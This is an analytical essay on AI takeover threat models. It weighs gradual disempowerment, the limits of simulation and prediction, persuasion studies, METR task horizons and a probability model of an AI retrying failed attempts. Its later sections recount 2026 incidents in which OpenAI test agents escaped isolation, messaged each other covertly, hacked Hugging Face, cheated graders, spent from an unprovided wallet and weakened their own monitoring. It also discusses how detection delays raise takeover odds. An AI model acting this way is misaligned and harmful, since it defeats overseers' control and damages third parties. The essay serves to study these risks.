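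*Takeover Not Required* also supports less than its title might suggest. It assumes that AIs will develop goals incompatible with human survival and carry out plans to achieve them. In its scenario, people willingly hand over the power grid and the financial system, so the AIs don't have to seize them. The willing handover helps explain why people might not take control back, but it doesn't show that AIs without hostile goals would be deadly.

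Kulveit and colleagues agree with the optimists that there is still time to act. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AIs may own. They expect such limits to be mostly temporary fixes, because people have a reason to get around any limit that costs them money, and countries that refuse to adopt it may pull ahead. Whether that time helps therefore depends largely on whether governments can agree to give up some of the profit.

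### Whether losing influence would be a catastrophe

Researchers usually define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A gradual loss of influence might be neither. Christiano concedes that people really would get richer for a while, and that there would be "legitimate arguments" about whether the purposes AI systems served were so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

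Kulveit and colleagues similarly concede that relative disempowerment might leave people living at least as well as they do now. They still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources toward ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live could disagree, and no fact about AI would settle the argument.

To persuade that person, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that relative disempowerment is likely to become absolute. They cite the English landowners, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs despite owning so much. But many of these landowners kept their houses and lived comfortably, far from starvation. The analogy may also be too reassuring, because factory owners still needed human workers and had property of their own that they needed the law to protect.

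If every AI does what its owner wants, the owners can tell their AIs to keep them fed. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition discourages this, because a firm that spends money on people's needs grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. In a vastly richer economy, a tiny tax could support everyone, but a government that no longer needed its citizens would have to keep collecting it for them indefinitely. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to worry about governments than as a prediction that markets alone would starve people who still owned part of the economy.

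Another objection, from *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is that Kulveit and colleagues' framework relies on societies already serving people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. If the framework overstates how much influence people have today, the rest of its analysis needs another look. Kulveit and colleagues say only that present systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Their point about dependence also applies where people have no vote, since even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

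Kasirzadeh faces a different version of the problem, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but because the world's economies recovered, it does little to show that a worldwide collapse would be permanent. A permanent collapse would require failures that destroy people's ability to rebuild in every region at once. Her scenario includes this outcome but doesn't establish how likely it is, and she calls for simulations of how AI-related failures interact to test and refine the idea.

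## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much an AI could work out before it tried anything. The answer depends partly on the limits of computing, since some calculations take more steps than any machine could perform. By late 2026 there is also some evidence from AIs that have searched genomes, advised beginners in a laboratory, written mathematical proofs and asked strangers for donations.

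### Calculating from known laws

Physicists know the Schrödinger equation, which governs the electrons in ordinary matter. In principle it determines a material's strength, colour and electrical conductivity. The computational physicist titotal, who works with approximate versions of the equation, uses table salt to show why knowing it is not enough.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. If a computer represents space as a coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension, a single electron has 10<sup>3</sup>, or 1,000, possible positions, and the computer can describe it with 1,000 numbers. But electrons repel one another, so the computer can't treat them separately. It has to store a number for every combination of positions, which makes 10<sup>3×28</sup> = 10<sup>84</sup> numbers. That is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, which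 is roughly 10<sup>80</sup>. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer a million times larger could handle only two more electrons.

Physicists get round this with approximations. The most common one, density functional theory (DFT), tracks only the average density of electrons at each point. In its simple form, the running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows with the fourth power. For a computer with 128 processor cores, titotal gives these rough times:

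| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

An impossible calculation has become one that can run overnight, which supports RobertM's point that people seldom need an exact result.

The approximations are less accurate, though. The band gap matters for electronics and determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Simple DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, the best version of GW was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find better approximations, and titotal mentions that quantum computers might also help. There must be some limit to the accuracy a computer can reach in a reasonable time, but nobody knows where it is.

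An AI could also avoid hard calculations by building only with materials that people already understand well. This helps, but the calculations describe a perfect crystal. A real piece of silicon contains unknown impurities, so you can't calculate its exact band gap even with unlimited computing power, and somebody has to measure it. The nanobot critic adds that simulations that use little computing power leave out weak attractions between molecules, which make the parts work in most designs for nanomachines. An AI could try to correct for this using published measurements, but some published results are wrong, and the AI would have trouble telling which ones without repeating the experiments.

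The best reply to titotal is Yudkowsky's point that an AI can ignore designs whose behavior it can't predict, since it needs only one that works. Researchers already do something similar when they look for new materials. They eliminate 90% of the candidates with a rough simulation, check the rest with a slower one, and make the remaining few in a laboratory. The simulations don't have to be very accurate because the laboratory tests determine which materials work.

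When an AI has no laboratory, small doubts about each part of a design add up. If a machine has 20 parts and the AI is 90% sure that each will work, the chance that all of them work is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. The AI could order ten different designs at once, which would raise the chance that at least one works to about 73% if the designs fail for unrelated reasons. But a flaw in the AI's simulation method could cause all ten to fail.

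### A nanofactory that stayed on the computer

Researchers have already tried to design part of a nanofactory by simulation. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build diamond structures atom by atom, hoping to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One task was to design a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation, the most promising tip for this tool failed in four out of five attempts. A later paper reported that the tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation.

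Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and nobody managed to do one. The project's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images of the surface. The tip of their microscope had to be the right shape down to the last atoms, and each time it lost that shape they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with.

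A superintelligence might have known which simulation to trust. It might also have foreseen the trouble with the microscope, but it would have needed to know how microscope tips behave in practice, which it could not have learned from simulations of the tool and the diamond alone.

Titotal guessed which of five steps in Yudkowsky's beaker story an AI could get right within a few tries and with almost no experiments. Titotal thought the AI could easily fool a protein supplier, but would be unlikely to succeed at designing the first factory, and even less likely to succeed at designing a weapon that works on everybody and setting it off everywhere at once. Titotal thought there was a more than 99% chance that calculation alone would not be enough for at least one step.

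These are guesses about a single plan, and titotal didn't conclude that every plan would fail. Titotal thought the remaining step, getting the first factory to build a better one, was probably also beyond exact calculation, but that this hardly mattered because mistakes at that stage would carry little risk. So a step that an AI can't calculate blocks a plan only if failing at it is expensive or attracts attention.

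### The falling apple

An AI also needs data, and people have argued since 2008 about how little would be enough. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) combines an argument with a short story, which tells his beaker story from the AI's point of view, with humans in the AI's place. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. More pictures arrive ten years apart, and physicists use them to work out that universe's laws. Over a very long time, people learn to talk to the beings who sent the pictures, read a few of their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that produce nanomachines. All this takes three days for the senders.

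Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. The story also contains his claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

In a reply, titotal argues that the video doesn't contain enough information. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart would attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, giving each an acceleration of 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre toward the other. (The figure in titotal's essay is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple over seven billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between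 two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he used a 160 kg ball and built a cage to keep out the wind.

A webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. The AI could explain the fall more simply by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's theory, it would have to imagine an unseen object 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as anything in the picture. At the end of the essay, titotal says that its two sample pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

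These are good arguments against an AI deducing general relativity from images of an apple, but Yudkowsky claimed only that it would have the theory on its list of hypotheses. One commenter argued that this takes surprisingly little data, because the basic laws of physics would probably fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a few images contain megabytes. Another answered that the AI would also have to work out that it is looking at an apple through a camera on a planet, and that these facts are much more complicated than the laws. Neither calculated how much data would be enough.

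An AI making a one-shot plan has to know which theory to build on, so a list that includes the right theory isn't enough. Such a list is much more useful to an AI that can experiment, because it can use the list to choose the test that would rule out the most possibilities.

As titotal points out, no real AI would be this short of data, because it could look up general relativity on Wikipedia. The hard part would be using known laws to build something new.

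### Pinball and the growth of small errors

Even a well-understood system can be impossible to predict if small errors grow quickly. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows this with a ball that bounces between three round disks without friction, following simple geometric rules.

Two possible paths for the ball, a tiny distance *d* apart, strike the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. If the disk's radius is *R*, the difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, at least a distance *L* away, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, every bounce makes the gap at least five times as wide, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup> × *d*.

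| Bounces | Smallest possible uncertainty | Roughly the size of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm | an atom |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm | a small virus |
| 8 | 0.04 mm | the width of a fine hair |
| 10 | 1 mm | a pinhead |
| 12 | 24 mm | more than the disk's radius |

After 12 bounces, a player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A more precise starting position doesn't help, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's speed less certain.

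The same formula shows how little a better measurement helps. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce. Knowing the position a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that some important facts about the future are unknowable, however intelligent the observer is.

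The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this argument proves too much, because humans can't predict chaotic systems either but still build cities and win wars. To show that an AI couldn't outsmart us, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world, which is hard to believe if we expect science to keep advancing. People can also make some chaotic systems predictable. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from the end of another, normally swings wildly, but shaking it very fast can hold it upright.

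Heninger explains how people become good at pinball despite the limit. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back to them, avoiding the disks as much as possible. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* thought control usually works this way, since only a fool gets into situations that require genius. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected that a capable AI would likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

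But catching the ball is a form of course correction, and the 12-bounce limit applies to a player who can't touch the ball after launching it. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a one-shot plan with many unpredictable steps, but a much smaller one for the kind of takeover that RobertM or Karnofsky has in mind.

### Using other people's experiments

An AI can sometimes skip an experiment because people have already done thousands of similar ones. AlphaFold is the best example. A laboratory used to need months or years to work out the shape of one protein, but AlphaFold 2 can often predict it in minutes. Its developer, DeepMind, trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and added to a public archive over half a century. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every measured structure.

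This ratio supports Yudkowsky's case, because one well-chosen set of experiments can replace a vast number of later ones. But no comparable archive exists for the parts of a self-copying nanomachine. A designer also needs to know more than a protein's shape. If the first factory has to respond to electrical signals, as titotal notes, the AI must also predict its electrical properties, and would be basing one uncertain model on another.

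Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, announced something similar in September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). It said that Claude, working with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists, had found a system resembling CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 that deserved a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One copy noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a string of short DNA repeats next to the genes for such an enzyme and an unknown protein. Other researchers had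 already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and the extra protein.

Humans then did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists made the system and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, as Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports. The headline overstates the finding, because nobody knows yet what the system does. Anthropic said that early experiments suggest it might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists had not reviewed the results when the company published them.

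Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he said the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He had studied the system for four years without publishing and worried that his team's data might have helped train the model, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Anthropic replied, according to the same report, that it had not trained Claude on the users' input, that its biologists couldn't see such conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

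If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude reasoned less and borrowed more than Anthropic believes. Either way, the search took less than a day to find a promising system in DNA that people had already collected and sequenced. People still have to do experiments to learn what the system does.

### Advice for inexperienced hands

Someone also has to carry out the experiments, and good advice doesn't guarantee success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block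 dangerous biology questions. Everyone could attempt each task as often as they liked.

To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI help had any effect.

The AI group looked somewhat better on other measures. About 69% of them learned to grow cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. But the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

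In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but, because of these errors, was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The models had done well on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to how much the models would help in the laboratory.

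This trial is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. It measured how well chatbots from 2025 could guide beginners, and developers have released much more capable models since then. An AI that hired experienced technicians would avoid most of the beginners' mistakes. But the trial is good evidence against the idea that correct instructions are all anyone needs, because about 95% of the people with AI help ran out of time even with unlimited attempts.

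### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians can find out whether a proof is correct without doing experiments. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, often within minutes.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a claimed proof of an important special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says those without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to read them. Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because Lean can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms but not that it means what its author intended.

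If most of the manuscripts hold up, they will show that an AI can produce a great deal of new knowledge without physical experiments, but not that it can do so without trial and error. An AI working on a proof can try an idea, find the gap and start again thousands of times without anyone outside the company knowing. Trial and error therefore takes the least time and effort in mathematics. A nanomachine designer with an equally fast way to check designs would hardly need a laboratory, but the available simulations are either too slow or too inaccurate.

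### Persuading people and predicting events

An AI that tried to take over with little new technology would have to influence people and predict what they do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that neither skill can be improved much. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

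Later evidence on persuasion counts against their view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So human experts are not close to the limit of persuasiveness.

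Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend their exact prediction, because many people give to charity willingly. Getting someone to donate a few pounds is much easier than getting them to betray their country. But a takeover might require little of the harder kind of persuasion. In Yudkowsky's story, for example, the person who mixes the proteins thinks it is an ordinary job.

Persuasion is also easy to practise, as Christiano's example of Bob shows, and an AI's failed attempt usually looks like an ordinary failed sales pitch. Persuasion is therefore better evidence about learning by trial and error than about one-shot planning.

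Without such practice, an AI has to guess what a particular person will do, and sometimes it has no information to base the guess on. In another version of titotal's password example, the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the user's first cat. The user's parents got the cat from someone else, who had already named it, so no analysis of the user's personality will reveal the name.

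Forecasting has a similar problem, and a fixed plan that depends on many forecasts can remain likely to fail even after the forecasts improve. Suppose a plan works only if the AI correctly predicts ten independent political events, and it has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It will get all ten right about 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each event improves to 90%, that chance rises to about 35%, so the plan still fails about two times in three.

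### Skills that need practice

Some people expect AIs to overcome these limits once they take over AI research itself. Inside a company's data centres, AIs would improve each new generation until one was better than humans at everything, including politics and engineering. Reed doubts this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), although he warns that some of his claims are "bombastic". The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

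Reed thinks that AIs, like people, become good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of actual programs to learn from, whereas for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning to negotiate from these would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a more efficient learner would need some examples, and for many tasks nobody has recorded any.

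Reed also doubts that AIs could use simulations in place of real experiments. To build a good simulation of a market, they would need to know what millions of customers want, and often the customers don't know themselves until they have to choose. An AI training on a poor simulation would improve its scores without improving at the real task. He cites SWE-bench, a programming test that takes problems from real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept.

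An AI might not need to know everything before it leaves the data centre, because it could learn quickly once it was out. Reed replies that its designers would need to test different ways of learning on a wide range of real problems to find out which works best. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a general ability to learn can carry over to problems that played no part in shaping it. Human brains did not evolve by doing calculus or flying aeroplanes, but people learned to do both. How far an AI's ability to learn would carry over is an open question.

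Even if Reed is right, AIs can still become dangerous. He expects them to improve by working throughout the economy, where companies are already using them. Learning this way would give people more time and make a sudden takeover from inside a data centre unlikely. But it would also give AIs the practice they lacked, with people's permission, much as in Cotra's story about Alex.

### How much experimenting a technology would take

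The debate would be easier to settle if somebody estimated how many experiments each dangerous technology requires. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says that almost nobody tries. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but much less about how difficult it is to build nanotechnology or a new bioweapon. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating assumptions about the number and speed of the AIs, and working out how long they would need. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that such an economy could double its energy supply within weeks.

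Epoch AI answers the objection that such estimates are hopeless by citing earlier successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel, but not gunpowder, could take a rocket into space. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that support its case.

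Tsiolkovsky didn't need to build a rocket to calculate correctly what physics would allow one to do, as Yudkowsky would expect. But his calculation didn't produce a working engine, and engineers spent much of the next four decades building and testing engines. Nobody knows how much of that time a superintelligence could have saved.

The answer is likely to vary a great deal from one field to another:

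| Field | What an AI can get from reasoning and existing data | What experiments still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physics | The laws that matter for most technology | Very little |
| Familiar materials | Good estimates and a short list of candidates | Measurements of the actual sample and a test of the finalists |
| Protein shapes | Predictions based on a large archive of past measurements | Unusual shapes, and how the protein behaves in use |
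| Machines made of new kinds of parts | Designs that physics appears to allow | How the parts behave together |
| Searching genomes | Promising genes within hours | What the genes do |
| Laboratory work | Instructions, some of them wrong | Practical skill and a check that the materials are right |
| Mathematics | Proofs that a computer can check | Nothing physical, though people must check what a formal statement means |
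| Persuasion | Arguments that can outperform human experts | How a particular person reacts, which is quick to find out |
| Politics and markets | Forecasts that get worse with distance | Choices that people have not made yet |

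## What happens when an AI system's attempt fails

An AI that makes a mistake partway through a plan may notice it and repair the damage. If the whole attempt fails, what happens next depends on how people respond and on what the AI, or the next one, learns from the failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much these second chances improve the AI's odds of success, and a series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026 shows how one company responded.

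### Small errors in long plans

Barak and Edelman give a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps with a 1% risk of a mistake at each. That figure applies if every mistake is fatal, as it would be in a one-shot plan. If the AI notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, each step has only a 0.1% chance of ending the plan. The chance of completing all 100 steps is then 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%, even though the AI makes mistakes just as often. It would finish a 1,000-step plan about 37% of the time.

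Correction doesn't help with a step that nobody can undo. If one of the 100 steps is irreversible and works only half the time, the overall chance of success falls from 90% to about 45%, and correcting every failure in the other steps would raise it only to 50%. An AI planning a takeover would therefore want to take as few irreversible steps as possible and leave them until late.

### How long AIs can stay on course

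The nonprofit METR tests how well AIs complete long tasks. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AIs attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating each AI's success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each AI a 50% and an 80% time horizon, which are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates.

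METR's paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

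Suppose a plan consists of ten tasks and the AI has a 50% chance of success each time it attempts one. Its chance of getting all ten right on the first attempt is about one in a thousand. If it can tell when it has failed and can try each task up to five times, its chance of finishing all ten rises to about 73%.

That calculation probably overstates how much retrying helps. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited retries, an AI with that pattern would finish all ten tasks less than 2% of the time, because each task has a one-in-three chance of being one it can't do. However, the AI in METR's runs started each attempt with no memory of its earlier failures. An AI that remembered what went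 wrong might eventually succeed, or find a way around the task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in AIs' time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The trend therefore supports RobertM's expectation that an AI will correct its course, and is much weaker evidence that it could write a flawless plan in advance. METR does report a little evidence of planning ahead, noting that AIs often write code in one go where people would need several rounds.

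If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working year in about twenty months. But METR's tasks mostly have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR has found that AIs do worse on messier work. Faisal reports that no model passed the judgment-heavy part of the new tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A takeover would consist largely of messy work, and the AI would have no automatic score for checking whether a step had succeeded.

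### Learning an unfamiliar puzzle

METR mostly tests skills that AIs have practised a lot in training. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts the AI in an unfamiliar puzzle world and measures how efficiently it learns what to do there. The AI has to act, see what happens and work out the rules.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the model. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one may be more relevant to what an AI could do if it tried, because a dangerous AI could also use software adapted to it. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average.

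Astra still solves these puzzles by trial and error. It learns more from each trial than people do, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but it is far from needing almost no trials. The puzzles are also easy to learn from, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and a bad move does no harm beyond using up a move. ARC Prize itself warns that they don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

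### What repeated attempts add up to

Outside a puzzle, a failed attempt may be the last one. Let *s* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failure ends all further attempts, for example because people shut the AI down. The AI succeeds straight away with probability *s*. With probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) it fails but can try again, which puts it back where it started. So if *E* is the chance that it eventually succeeds,

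*E* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*E*

and solving for *E* gives

*E* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Chance that a failure is final (*d*) | Eventual success if *s* = 1% | If *s* = 5% | If *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

An AI whose plans each have a 5% chance of working poses a modest threat if people stop it for good after its first failure. If each failure has only a 10% chance (*d*) of getting it stopped, it eventually succeeds about a third of the time. Halving *d* doubles the AI's odds of eventual success, as does doubling its odds on each attempt. An AI that can't devise a good plan may therefore still win if it can usually try again after failing.

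The formula assumes that *s* and *d* never change, that the AI always tries again when it can, and that it has unlimited time. In reality both sides would learn. If *d* stays at 10% and the AI learns enough from each failure to raise its chance by five percentage points, from 5% to 10%, then to 15% and so on, its chance of eventual success rises from 34% to about 66%. If the defenders learn more instead, so that each failure halves the AI's chance, its chance of eventual success is only about 9%. That figure could never exceed 10%, even if nobody stopped the AI, because 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on adds up to 10%. This second case is close to what titotal expects from warning shots.

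But an AI may learn from all of its failures, including those that people don't know about and so can't learn from. It also benefits if people are slow to find out. Suppose it makes one attempt a day, each with a 5% chance of success, and people discover this only after eight days and then stop it for good. By then it has had about a 34% chance of succeeding, the same as if it had unlimited time but faced a 10% risk of being stopped after each failure.

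### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents, meaning models set up to carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the test. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As far as anyone knows, neither this attack nor any of the other incidents of 2026 was an attempt at takeover. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. (The investigators came from METR and another research group, Redwood Research.)

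People had several opportunities to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents that were supposed to be isolated started leaving messages for one another on 12 May. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet, and around the same time a team inside OpenAI saw signs of both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared system and crashed it. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to the system, took it offline and revoked that access. It restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

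The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, which ran the agents, did not notice until its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and more than two months after the first unauthorised message. That alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

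The agents had been doing trial and error as a group. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone. Often this was because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

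The group also wasted a great deal of effort because of a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and thought the scoring system would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score". Sceptics would expect mistakes like this from an AI that has to reason from documents about a system it can't inspect. But this mistake was also the reason the agents carried on and attacked another company.

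Some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left without joining in. At least one agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to. A group like this can carry on even when many of its members refuse, so AIs that usually behave well give people only limited protection.

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning when they use tools in training and tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

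OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. It had already been monitoring much of its training and internal programming work in a similar way, but had not applied the monitors to these tests.

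### Failures that came to light later

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's public list had reached 19 by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should take these actions.

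| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Hospital data download | June | By September | Mid-October |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Agents exceeding their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September |
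| Research model gaining limited internet access | September | About 20 September | Late September |
| Two agents weakening their own monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | 20 October |

An AI may even gain from misbehaviour that nobody notices. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect, which makes the cheating more likely next time. Cotra's Alex learns to mislead its graders in the same way. The training process changes the AI, so the AI doesn't have to understand this or remember what it did.

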